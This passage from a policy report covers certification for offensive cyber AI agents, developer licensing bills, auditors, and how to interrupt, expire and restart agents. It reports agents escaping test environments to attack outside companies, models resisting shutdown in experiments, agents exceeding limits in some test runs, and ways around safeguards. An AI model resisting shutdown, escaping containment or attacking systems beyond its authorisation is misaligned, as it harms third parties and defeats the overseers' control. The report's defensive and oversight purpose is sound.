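| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
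| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

If the retailer wants an agent to attack its own web shop as a penetration test, it would need Red Team Access. Anthropic asks an in-house team for evidence of a real security programme, such as a certificate under ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) or a scheme, running for at least a year, that pays people to report flaws. The retailer would have to name its testing team and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also have to show that the testers are competent, for example with professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. If the retailer hires outside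 testers, their firm applies instead and needs a further approval to work on customers' systems.

Anthropic checks an applicant's identity more thoroughly than its security practices. It prefers evidence of identity from public registers and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But the applicant only has to attest that security controls, such as background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic, are in place. A company can be sincerely mistaken about its own controls, as OpenAI was in July about how well it had isolated its test sandboxes.

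Access is easier to withdraw than to obtain. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation in either of the two upper tiers that exceeds its user limit automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI's help page describes how to apply but gives no procedure for withdrawal, and neither company's page offers an appeal to anyone outside the company. Wide discretion allows a fast response to misuse, but a hospital could lose its main tool in the middle of an attack and have nobody independent to appeal to.

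### Private firms that attack for the government

Both companies let customers target only systems that the customers own or have permission to test. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a different arrangement, which the US president ordered in a 2026 National Security Memorandum. Approved private firms would carry out surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign cybercrime groups under federal control, with the government's authorisation replacing the targets' permission.

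The memo rules out operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to reach the level of an armed attack under international law. Its rule for choosing targets is looser, because the programme treats a group as a criminal target unless the intelligence agencies clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. If the intelligence is incomplete, a private company's agent could enter a foreign state's network.

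According to a Just Security commentary, nothing in the memo excludes AI agents. The commentary proposes eight conditions for using them, including tests on realistic and secure ranges, tamper-proof logs, a narrower set of targets, and a built-in way to constrain or shut down the agent. It also proposes that senior officials certify that a system is technically fit and that political leaders certify that using it is appropriate. Congressional committees would receive the reasons for every decision, including refusals. Separating fitness from appropriateness makes sense for civilian certificates too, because an agent can work as designed and still be used against a system that nobody should attack.

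A firm with government approval might still not get access to a suitable model. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access. However, it reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, so its vetting is only partly separate from the state.

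### Tying release to measured ability

The company programmes begin by assessing the customer, whereas Zhuo and colleagues would begin by assessing the agent. Its developer would run each version through standard tests of offensive capability and assign it to a release tier, which would determine where and how it may operate. Offensive agents would stay inside audited ranges, which are faithful copies of real systems with strict network isolation and as few permissions as possible. Tamper-evident logs would record every tool call and failure. The findings would leave the range as suggested patches, as tests that show whether a repaired flaw stays repaired, and as training material for separate defensive agents. Only the defensive agents, which detect, diagnose and repair flaws, would go on general release.

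This arrangement would suit a software company, which can put a complete copy of its product in a range. The retailer would get less from it, because its weakest point may be the connection between the live shop and the payment company, which whoever builds the copy might forget to include. The boundary between the two kinds of agent may also be hard to maintain, since an agent that can diagnose the cause of a flaw has much of the information an attacker needs. The proposal dates from February 2026, and incidents that summer showed that supposedly isolated test environments can leak.

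Still, grading the agent works well alongside vetting the user. Users of a weak agent need few checks, while a strong agent could require a certified organisation for live systems and an audited range for everything else. OpenAI already does something a little like this by requiring Red approval for GPT-6.2 Astra. A public regime would add the test scores that move a model into a stricter tier, which OpenAI's help page does not give.

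### Certifying developers and their models

Vetting customers does not protect against a model that escapes before it has customers. In the United States, the existing scheme for checking models before release is a voluntary framework created by an executive order of June 2026. It gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by late July the White House had sent draft standards to the leading developers for comment but had published nothing. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release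 Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Thirty days is enough to run existing tests. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, ten consecutive attempts at the Zero Energy range would take less than a week. But if a model solved every available test, the testers could not build a harder range in time, since AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. They would then have to report that the model's ability exceeded what they could measure, and someone would have to decide whether that justified delaying the release.

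It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The Lawfare analysis calls it a licensing system in practice. The government had already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An unpublished standard backed by such pressure seems worse than an open licence in one respect, because developers can't prepare properly for the test and outsiders can't tell whether a released model passed.

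Three proposals in Congress would put developer checks into law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed public text. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others. The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

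A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed reviewer to judge whether its framework and practices are adequate. This review matters because a company can pass a compliance audit by following a weak framework.

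The reviewer judges whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The text defines that risk as a foreseeable contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company can estimate next year's sales much more easily than the chance of a rare disaster, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

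Another weakness is that the July text lets the regulator raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Z.ai's 2025 revenue, for example, would exceed the $50 million threshold, but the company would count as large only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing and money, more of them will fall outside the law, and Congress would have to pass a new act to cover them.

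In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December as part of a larger package, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and is the closest of the three to a conventional licence. The SAFE AI Act comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and the Republican Celeste Maloy. A release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists required safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Transformer adds that the draft would place government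 evaluators inside AI companies, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At AISI's estimated rate of progress, the best models would by then be able to complete tasks about 14 times as long.

| Proposal | Check on the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | Framework not public |
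| FRONTIER Act | July text: published framework, yearly audit and, for the largest companies, licensed review | Revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety framework and government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft; not law |

According to Transformer, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Approval before release is the simplest of these checks to understand and enforce, but it may come too late for offensive agents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when one of them was a prototype with no release planned. The FRONTIER Act's July text partly addresses this by requiring a developer's framework to cover decisions about internal use as well as release. If a model has strong offensive skills,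 an outside check would be more useful before the developer tests it on anything with a possible route to the internet.

### Certifying the auditors

Outside testers of offensive agents need to meet the same conditions as any other user, because testing an agent means running it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Lau and colleagues write that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. AISI had a similar incident that month. A tester's certificate should therefore cover containment as well as technical skill and independence.

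The FRONTIER Act's July text focuses on the skill and independence of its licensed reviewers, which it calls independent verification organisations. An applicant would submit a plan that sets out its tests, staff qualifications and subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It would also have to disclose its funding. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a licence if the plan proved materially misleading, if the reviewer lost its independence from the AI industry, or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

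California legislators had proposed similar ideas in 2025. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some legal protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection gives companies a reason to seek certification, but it makes a careless certifier more dangerous, because injured people could find it harder to win compensation. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dealt with auditors. It would require them to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and let the public report misconduct. Enrolment makes the auditors' identities public and creates a record of complaints, but it is a much weaker check than examining their methods.

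None of this removes the main worry about private auditors, which is that the laboratories they judge also pay them. A laboratory can choose a lenient auditor and replace a strict one. Few companies are large enough to need these audits, so losing one client could ruin a small auditing firm. Credit-rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The FRONTIER Act's July text bars the compliance auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other but lets the developer pay for the audit, so an auditor could still be lenient in order to be hired again.

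The July text partly addresses this problem for licensed reviewers. A reviewer loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The risk of losing its whole business should outweigh a reviewer's wish to please one client, provided that failures come to light. However, the exception could tempt a cautious reviewer to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the important warning hard to find.

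A regulator could break the link more directly by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Lau and colleagues note that in July the administration was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. It would spread the cost across the industry but would still depend on the industry as a whole. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid that dependence, but the government would have to compete with the laboratories for the few people who can do the work. The best compromise for a market this small seems to be private auditors assigned by the regulator, with public testers repeating a sample of their work.

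### What a usable certificate would contain

The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed in Congress, would ask the US standards agency NIST for guidelines on tracking agents, verifying their builders and monitoring their actions, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill, the companies' conditions and the proposals above suggest what a certificate for a user should contain.

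| Item | What the certificate records | How someone else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The legal entity, the testing team and everyone with access | Public registers and identity documents |
| Authorised targets | The systems the agent may attack, the dates and each owner's consent | The owners confirm it |
| Containment | Every route from the agent's machines to other systems | A tester tries to get out |
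| Logs | Tool calls and network requests, stored where the agent cannot alter them | An auditor compares a sample with separate network records |
| Demonstrated stop | Who can order a stop and how long it takes | A timed drill |
| Expiry | An end date and the changes that end the certificate early | The model provider refuses access after that date |
| Revocation | Who may suspend it, on what grounds, and how to appeal | Providers consult a shared register |

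For the retailer, the list of targets would include its own login page and stock database. The payment company's servers would appear only if the payment company agreed. The list alone doesn't restrict the agent, so the retailer's network should block every address that isn't on it. OpenAI advises its Daybreak customers to specify authorised systems and enforce those limits through the agent's permissions. The certificate should also record services that the agent can reach indirectly, since one of those was the way out in July.

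Logs have to last long enough for someone to notice a problem. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default retention period of 30 days for Mythos models. AISI took three days to notice its July incident, so 30 days would have been ample. But Just Security describes a month-long attack on Mexican government agencies, carried out with Claude's help. In a case like that, the record of the first break-in might disappear before anyone looked for it. Ninety days would be a safer minimum for the strongest agents, although longer storage gives an intruder more confidential material to steal.

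The security controls that Anthropic lists for applicants do not include demonstrating that they can stop an agent, which is a serious omission. The certificate should give separate times for ending inference, cutting network access, revoking credentials and removing whatever the agent has left on other machines, because the last step can take much longer than the others.

Six months is a reasonable maximum term for a certificate because, at AISI's estimated rate of progress, the length of task that the best models can complete more than doubles in that time. Any change that calls for a new capability test should also end the certificate early. Revocation has to be faster still, so the provider or regulator should be able to suspend access at once and then give the organisation a hearing within days. A shared register would prevent a customer that Anthropic had removed for misuse from presenting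 itself to OpenAI as a new applicant.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and small defenders

If a criminal steals the login of one of the retailer's testers, the retailer's certificate is still genuine, and the model provider sees a customer in good standing. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its extra identity and use checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Hardware keys help because a fake login page cannot capture them as it can a password. Requiring requests to come from an approved network also helps, since the thief then has to break into the retailer's network as well as the account.

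Long-lived credentials for programs are a weaker point. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access permits keys that last seven days. From then on, Anthropic will require a system that issues programs with short-lived credentials. A thief who stole a fresh seven-day key to a model as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra would have time for ten attacks on the scale of Zero Energy one after another, and for more if they ran in parallel. A thief could still use a short-lived credential until it expired or someone noticed. The list of targets is the better protection here, because a thief who has to use the retailer's own machines could attack only the systems on that list.

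Insiders are harder to screen out because the identities they present are genuine. Anthropic's upper tiers limit the number of users, require background checks and allow only organisation-controlled devices. Its data-retention rule lets the company look for misuse without relying on the customer to report it. These measures make an insider easier to catch, but a trusted tester may need only one night to misuse the agent. The retailer could therefore require a second person to approve any change to the list of targets. No one person should control both the agent and its logs.

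An agent can also misbehave when the people running it mean no harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would probably have passed almost any test of identity, reputation and expertise, yet each had agents that attacked outsiders. This is the best argument for making containment and a demonstrated ability to stop the agent central to a certificate. Training may help as well. IBTimes Australia reports a test without the safety instructions used in deployment, in which GPT-5.6-Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. At the lower rate, an organisation would still expect about seven violations in 10,000 runs.

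Small defenders also object that certification may keep tools from them that attackers get anyway. Many have met high refusal rates on leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own figures support part of the complaint, since GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue completed only 2.0% of advanced requests. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls stop working once models become widely available, because others can leak, copy or independently rebuild the models.

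The companies offer several routes to access. Individuals can apply to both programmes for defensive access, and anyone can use the ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws. Anthropic lets a small testing firm without the usual accreditations qualify for Red Team Access if it has two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Small organisations can buy help from a certified firm. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners, including IBM and Cloudflare, that can use the restricted models on behalf of customers without giving those customers access. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources.

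These replies work better for planned testing than for emergencies. Small testing firms must have been registered for at least a year, which excludes new ones however skilled their staff. Reviews for Red Team Access take two weeks or more, while an intruder may need only hours. Hiring a partner costs money, and during a widespread attack the partner will have other customers. Organisations outside the United States face extra uncertainty because the US government takes part in the review. Hugging Face got through its emergency in July only because it could run an open-weight model that did not refuse its requests.

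OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective checks that it could automate. That principle is fair for moderately capable models but becomes harder to apply as models improve, because a criminal with a valid passport can pass an identity check. OpenAI itself now requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A regime could keep more of the principle by certifying small defenders before they need help. For example, a hospital could qualify once for emergency access, limited to its own systems and to a few days at a time, and switch it on when an attack began. The agent would still need a tested kill switch, but the hospital wouldn't have to prove its identity during the attack.

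## Building software and network interrupts

A certified retailer's agent can still go wrong, and someone then has to decide where to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive interrupt, or combination of interrupts, that will halt the incident. When an organisation rents its model over the internet, software and network controls can interrupt the agent at five main points: the user account, the model service, the harness, the credentials and the network connection.

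### Five places to stop an agent

Suppose again that the retailer's agent has broken into the payment company. The agent runs on cloud servers that the retailer rents, and it sends its requests to a model on the developer's servers.

| Place | Who controls it | When a stop takes effect | What keeps running | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Model developer | At the agent's next request to the model | The harness and anything it has already started | Other programs on the same account |
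| Model service | Model developer or the cloud company that hosts the model | As soon as the servers refuse requests | Every customer's harness, with actions already under way | Every customer of that model |
| Harness | The retailer or its cloud company | When the process ends | Tasks on other machines and copies of the harness elsewhere | Other agents in the same harness |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | When a service next checks them | Jobs that a service has already accepted | People and programs that share the credential |
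| Network connection | The retailer's network staff or its cloud company | Almost at once on the blocked route | Work on both sides of the block | Everything else that uses the route |

Suspending the account is quick and fairly narrow, especially if the retailer has given each agent its own account. But the harness may be able to switch to a different model. The law professor Thinh Nguyen, quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, compares the model to an actor with understudies. A harness that loses its connection to OpenAI could switch to Anthropic, then to another American company, then to a Chinese model. Because a harness can be only 20 to 30 lines of code and run almost anywhere, Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

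That conclusion applies to an agent that has already copied its harness elsewhere and found another model to use. The retailer's agent can switch models only if it has access to a second account or to hardware powerful enough to run a downloaded model. The retailer can make switching much harder by keeping spare keys off the agent's machines and blocking the addresses of other model providers.

Stopping the model service affects every customer, so it makes sense only when the model is at fault, for example when someone has published an easy way around its safeguards. If a single agent misbehaves, the retailer would do better to stop the harness, which it controls directly. This ends the loop that turns the model's outputs into actions. However, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent can trigger further activity. Many servers automatically restart a program that crashes,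 for instance, and a supervising agent may hand an unfinished task to another agent.

The shutdown software therefore needs a record of which task started which. It can then disable schedules, cancel running and pending tasks and revoke access in a sensible order. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that if the record is incomplete, the operator may also have to interrupt unrelated work.

Revoking a credential does not always stop an agent immediately, because some services check credentials only at the start of a session or cache an earlier approval. The agent may also have used its credential to create others for sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a form of revocation that invalidates every credential derived from the original, including those of sub-agents, whether or not the agent cooperates. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend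 giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it. The retailer could then revoke the agent's access without locking out an employee.

Cutting the network connection is the best first move in this case because it stops the agent from sending new commands to the payment company. It works best if the retailer has prepared for it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to block connections by default, list the exceptions, and separate the machines that run the agent from those that run the model. This separation lets the retailer cut the agent off from its model while keeping the agent's machine available to investigators.

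Some connections are easy to overlook, such as the shared store of software components through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in the July incident. The agents were meant to read the store but not change it. Perez points out that this channel was another place to interrupt them, and that none of the 40 legal and policy instruments he surveyed covers it.

### Work that has already left the agent

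An agent's task can still run after an operator has used several methods to stop it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent queues a task on another company's server. The operator then cancels the agent's work, revokes its token and sees its process exit. All three steps succeed, but the other server has already accepted the task and carries it out. Deleting the program that handles the queue would be a poor solution because that program may also be doing legitimate work for someone else.

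Zhu and Wang propose giving each authorisation a generation number. A stop retires the current number, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could still complete one of the agent's actions then installs a "fence", which checks each action as it is attempted and rejects any carrying the retired number. In three test runs, the operator either cancelled the task or retired the number without a fence, and the scheduled action went through each time. The fence blocked the action in two further runs, and the action also failed after a restart and when an outdated process attempted it.

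These were small tests of the researchers' own software, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would work across real companies. The payment company would have to install a fence on its own servers, and it has little reason to do so for a retailer's agent. Still, the system reports the result as "indeterminate" if evidence is missing and never counts a time-out as a successful stop, a practice that would improve any kill switch.

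### Choosing how hard to stop

An operator who can only shut everything down will hesitate to act on weak evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends a range of responses, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination. It leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds, in proportion to how serious the problem is.

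Throttling limits how many requests an agent can make in a given time. It suits an ambiguous warning, such as a sudden rise in traffic, because it gives someone time to check the logs. It offers little protection against an agent that can do serious damage with one command, such as by deleting a database.

Disabling a capability suits a problem confined to one tool. The retailer might switch off its agent's network scanner and let the agent continue reviewing code. Regulators have used the same approach with cars. Perez notes that when the US safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the company sent out a software update with new alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. The approach is less reliable for offensive agents, because an agent that can still write and run code may be able to build a replacement. A milder option is to require a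 person's approval before each risky action.

Suspension freezes the agent but keeps its memory and unfinished work. It is appropriate when there is good evidence of an unauthorised action but nobody yet knows the cause. If the investigation clears the agent, it can resume work, although some of its sessions may have expired.

A full shutdown ends the agent's processes, cancels its pending tasks and revokes its access. It is appropriate after a confirmed break-in or any attempt to interfere with the controls. Perez explains that machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled halt first. An agent's operator has a similar choice. Letting the agent finish saving a customer's order avoids a corrupted record, but an agent that is copying the customer database should be disconnected immediately.

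Operators can combine either suspension or shutdown with a fallback to an older system, such as a simpler model, a conventional program or staff with paper forms. A fallback is the right choice when the service has to continue without the agent.

The operator must also choose how widely to apply the response. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. An operator can therefore shut down one session while throttling the rest of the account.

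For offensive agents with real network access, the gentle steps should usually be brief or left out. Pausing a security test for an hour does the retailer little harm, but an agent that spends an hour inside the payment company's systems could do a great deal. OpenAI's new procedure, for example, requires staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

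### What a reliable interrupt requires

The agent must not be able to change, delay or switch off the interrupt. Telling the agent to accept shutdown is not enough. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the standing instructions instead of the user's message. The control software should therefore run on separate machines, under administrator accounts that the agent's credentials can't access. The agent also shouldn't have permission to edit the rules that trigger the interrupt, even if its job includes maintaining other security rules.

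The interrupt must also work after an attacker, or the agent itself, has compromised one component. Suppose that two methods of stopping the agent each fail in 5% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both methods will fail in only 0.25% of emergencies. But if the same administrator password controls both, whoever steals it can disable both. To avoid this, the retailer could let its network staff block the connection and have a different team, with different accounts, ask the model developer to suspend access.

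A third requirement is to preserve evidence so that investigators can find out what the agent did. A hasty stop can destroy that evidence. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs, as Perez notes, and wiping a server removes programs that the agent left there. If logs are continuously copied to a separate store, the operator can stop the agent quickly without losing them. If there is time, the operator can also save a copy of the machine's memory before shutting it down.

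Finally, the stop must leave other services in a safe state. In July 2013 a railway crew parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes. Firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and left the locomotive switched off, following the railway's instructions. With no engine running to maintain pressure, the air brakes gradually released. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. Perez recounts the disaster to show that a law about stopping also has to cover what keeps a system safe once it has stopped.

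Some of an agent's tasks may need to continue after it is stopped, such as keeping a hospital's stock records up to date or renewing a security certificate. Before deployment, the operator should list every such task and arrange for something else to take over if the agent stops. Stopping an agent can also leave transactions unfinished. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction that an agent has already sent to another system. The payment may still go through, so someone has to find out whether it is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

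Few organisations seem ready for this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a Kiteworks survey in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The survey's 459 respondents worked in security and compliance, so they should know what their organisations can do, but Kiteworks sells data-security software and benefits from an alarming result.

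### Permission that lapses

Every stop described so far depends on a command reaching the right place. If a network fault, an attacker or the agent blocks the command, the agent keeps its access. The alternative is to grant permission for a short time and let it lapse unless a separate service renews it. British railways once used a similar default. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez quotes, a driver who ran over a warning charge on the track had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal came, the driver had to treat that as a sign of danger.

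Suppose the retailer's agent gets permissions that last five minutes. If the agent becomes unreachable, it loses its authorised access within five minutes, even if nobody notices. Each service must check the expiry time against its own clock, because an agent might tamper with a check inside its own harness. Five minutes is only about half a percent of the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took on the Zero Energy range. But it is ample time to delete files or send a payment, so the most dangerous permissions should last only seconds or cover a single action.

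The drawback is that the agent now depends on the renewal service. If that service is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year (0.1% of 8,760 hours), and in the worst case legitimate work stops for all of that time.

The length of each outage matters as much as the total downtime. If the agent renews its five-minute permission every minute, it always has at least four minutes left when an outage begins. The renewal service could then fail 175 times a year for three minutes at a time without interrupting any work. The same downtime in a single outage of nearly nine hours would halt the agent for almost the whole period.

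A second renewal service would reduce downtime. If the two services fail independently and either can renew a permission, both will be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But an order to stop renewing must then reach both services, and a thief who controls either one can keep a dangerous agent running. Requiring both services to approve each renewal would remove that weakness but increase the expected downtime to about 17.5 hours a year. A hospital might reasonably let either service renew permissions for a scheduling agent but require both for an agent that can attack networks.

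| Arrangement | Expected downtime per year | What a thief must control to keep an agent running |
|---|---|---|
| One renewal service | 8.8 hours | That service |
| Two services, either can renew | 32 seconds | Either service |
| Two services, both must renew | 17.5 hours | Both services |

Renewal offers no protection if the service approves every request automatically, because a misbehaving agent will keep asking. Before approving a request, the service should check that the agent's logs are still arriving, that nobody has raised an alarm and that the owner still wants the task done. Some proposals would apply the same principle to chips, which would stop working unless their licences were renewed.

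Access that the agent obtained without authorisation does not lapse, because the renewal service controls only the permissions it issued. A password stolen from the payment company, or an account the agent created there, can still work after the retailer's permissions expire. More generally, Zhu and Wang argue that expiry works only if the issuer controls every use of a credential and the system also covers derived credentials and accepted jobs.

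Expiry still limits what the agent can do with its stolen access. If its permission to use the model lapses too, it can't plan its next step unless it finds another model.

The two methods work best together because a command can stop an agent in seconds but needs a working connection, while expiry works without one.

### Harm to those who depend on the model

One objection to kill switches is that a sudden shutdown could cause a disaster. Hospitals, banks and utilities may have built a model into their daily work, and the people they serve would suffer if it disappeared. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June was sudden. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that British users lost access without warning. A white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI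 access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argues that Britain should rethink its use of overseas models in critical infrastructure, partly because the US government has shown that it can have them withdrawn.

Small organisations may be hit hardest. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies can afford to invest in a wide range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. Restoring a service can also take much longer than stopping it. In one of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent diverts power from a country's desalination plants. After the agent is halted, the plants still need days to recover before the water returns.

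Supporters of kill switches can reply that most emergencies don't require withdrawing a whole model. Stopping the retailer's agent need not affect any hospital. Developers can also keep records that would let them cut off one group of users without cutting off the rest, which Anthropic was unable to do in June. ITPro's interviewees recommend that organisations list every important process that relies on a model, prepare a fallback plan for each and, where possible, have a second provider.

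These measures help, but staff who have not used the paper forms for two years will be slow with them, and if a thousand hospitals switch to the same second provider on the same afternoon, it may not have enough servers. Exempting hospitals from shutdown altogether would make a hospital's login extremely valuable to a criminal. A better rule would give critical services a separate pool of servers and more time to switch over, while keeping the power to stop them.

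The objection is therefore weak against interrupts for single agents and much stronger against those that affect a whole model. Operators should expect a model-wide stop to hurt people, and should use it only if leaving the model running would probably do more harm.

### The switch as a target

A kill switch gives whoever controls it the power to interrupt other people's work. TJ Marlin, head of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, warns in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract thieves, extortionists and people who forge shutdown orders. Attackers have targeted safety systems before, as they did with the Triton malware in 2017.

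Forged orders are already a practical problem. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. A separate system, not the agent, should check the sender's identity using something harder to copy than a name, and confirm that the sender is authorized to order that particular stop.

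Strict checks can also delay a genuine stop. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters. According to Perez, it put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when their clothing caught in an escalator. A sensible compromise is to make narrow stops easier than broad ones. Any member of the retailer's security team could stop a single agent, but stopping the whole account would require two people. If only one were awake, that person could stop the account alone, but the stop would end after 15 minutes unless a colleague confirmed it.

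Limiting what the switch can do also makes it less attractive to steal. It should be able to stop an agent but not to start one, read its data or give it new permissions. Extortion works only if the victim can't quickly undo the damage, so the people who can restart the service should use separate accounts from those who can stop it. The operator should record every use of the switch in a log that neither group can alter.

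If an agent's permissions expire unless renewed, an attacker can no longer keep it running just by blocking the stop command, but could halt every agent by flooding the renewal service with traffic. An organisation should protect that service as carefully as the kill switch and decide in advance which harmless tasks may continue if the service fails.

These precautions answer much of the objection for an ordinary company, whose switch affects only its own agents. A model developer's master switch is more dangerous because one forged order could disrupt millions of users, so it needs stronger checks and a well-rehearsed way to reverse a false order.

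### Starting again safely

Turning an agent back on can repeat the original accident. Perez describes in detail a useful model from aviation. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, based on evidence that the airline industry had removed the danger. Each aircraft still had to undergo specified corrections before flying again, and the return to service also involved new pilot training.

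Anthropic's models came back in a similar way, but much faster. The government had been worried about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, so the company trained a classifier to block it, then restored access in stages. Perez observes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover how to restore access.

The retailer's first step would be to find out why the agent attacked the payment company and fix the cause. If the cause was a network that allowed connections to any address, restarting the agent with the same settings would risk another break-in. The payment company should also confirm that it has closed the accounts and removed the programs the agent left behind, because the restarted agent might otherwise find them and use them to get back in.

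The retailer should then start from a clean copy of the harness. The agent's saved memory may contain the plan that caused it to misbehave, so investigators should keep it as evidence and not load it into the new agent. The new agent also needs new credentials. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's OpenShell, software that runs agents in sandboxes, invalidates the old credentials and issues new ones whenever a sandbox restarts.

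Each unfinished task needs a separate decision, because a simple restart might repeat a payment that went through just before the stop or send a customer a second refund. Zhu and Wang cite tests of agent software in which this kind of replay occurred. The retailer can prevent it by giving each transaction a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed.

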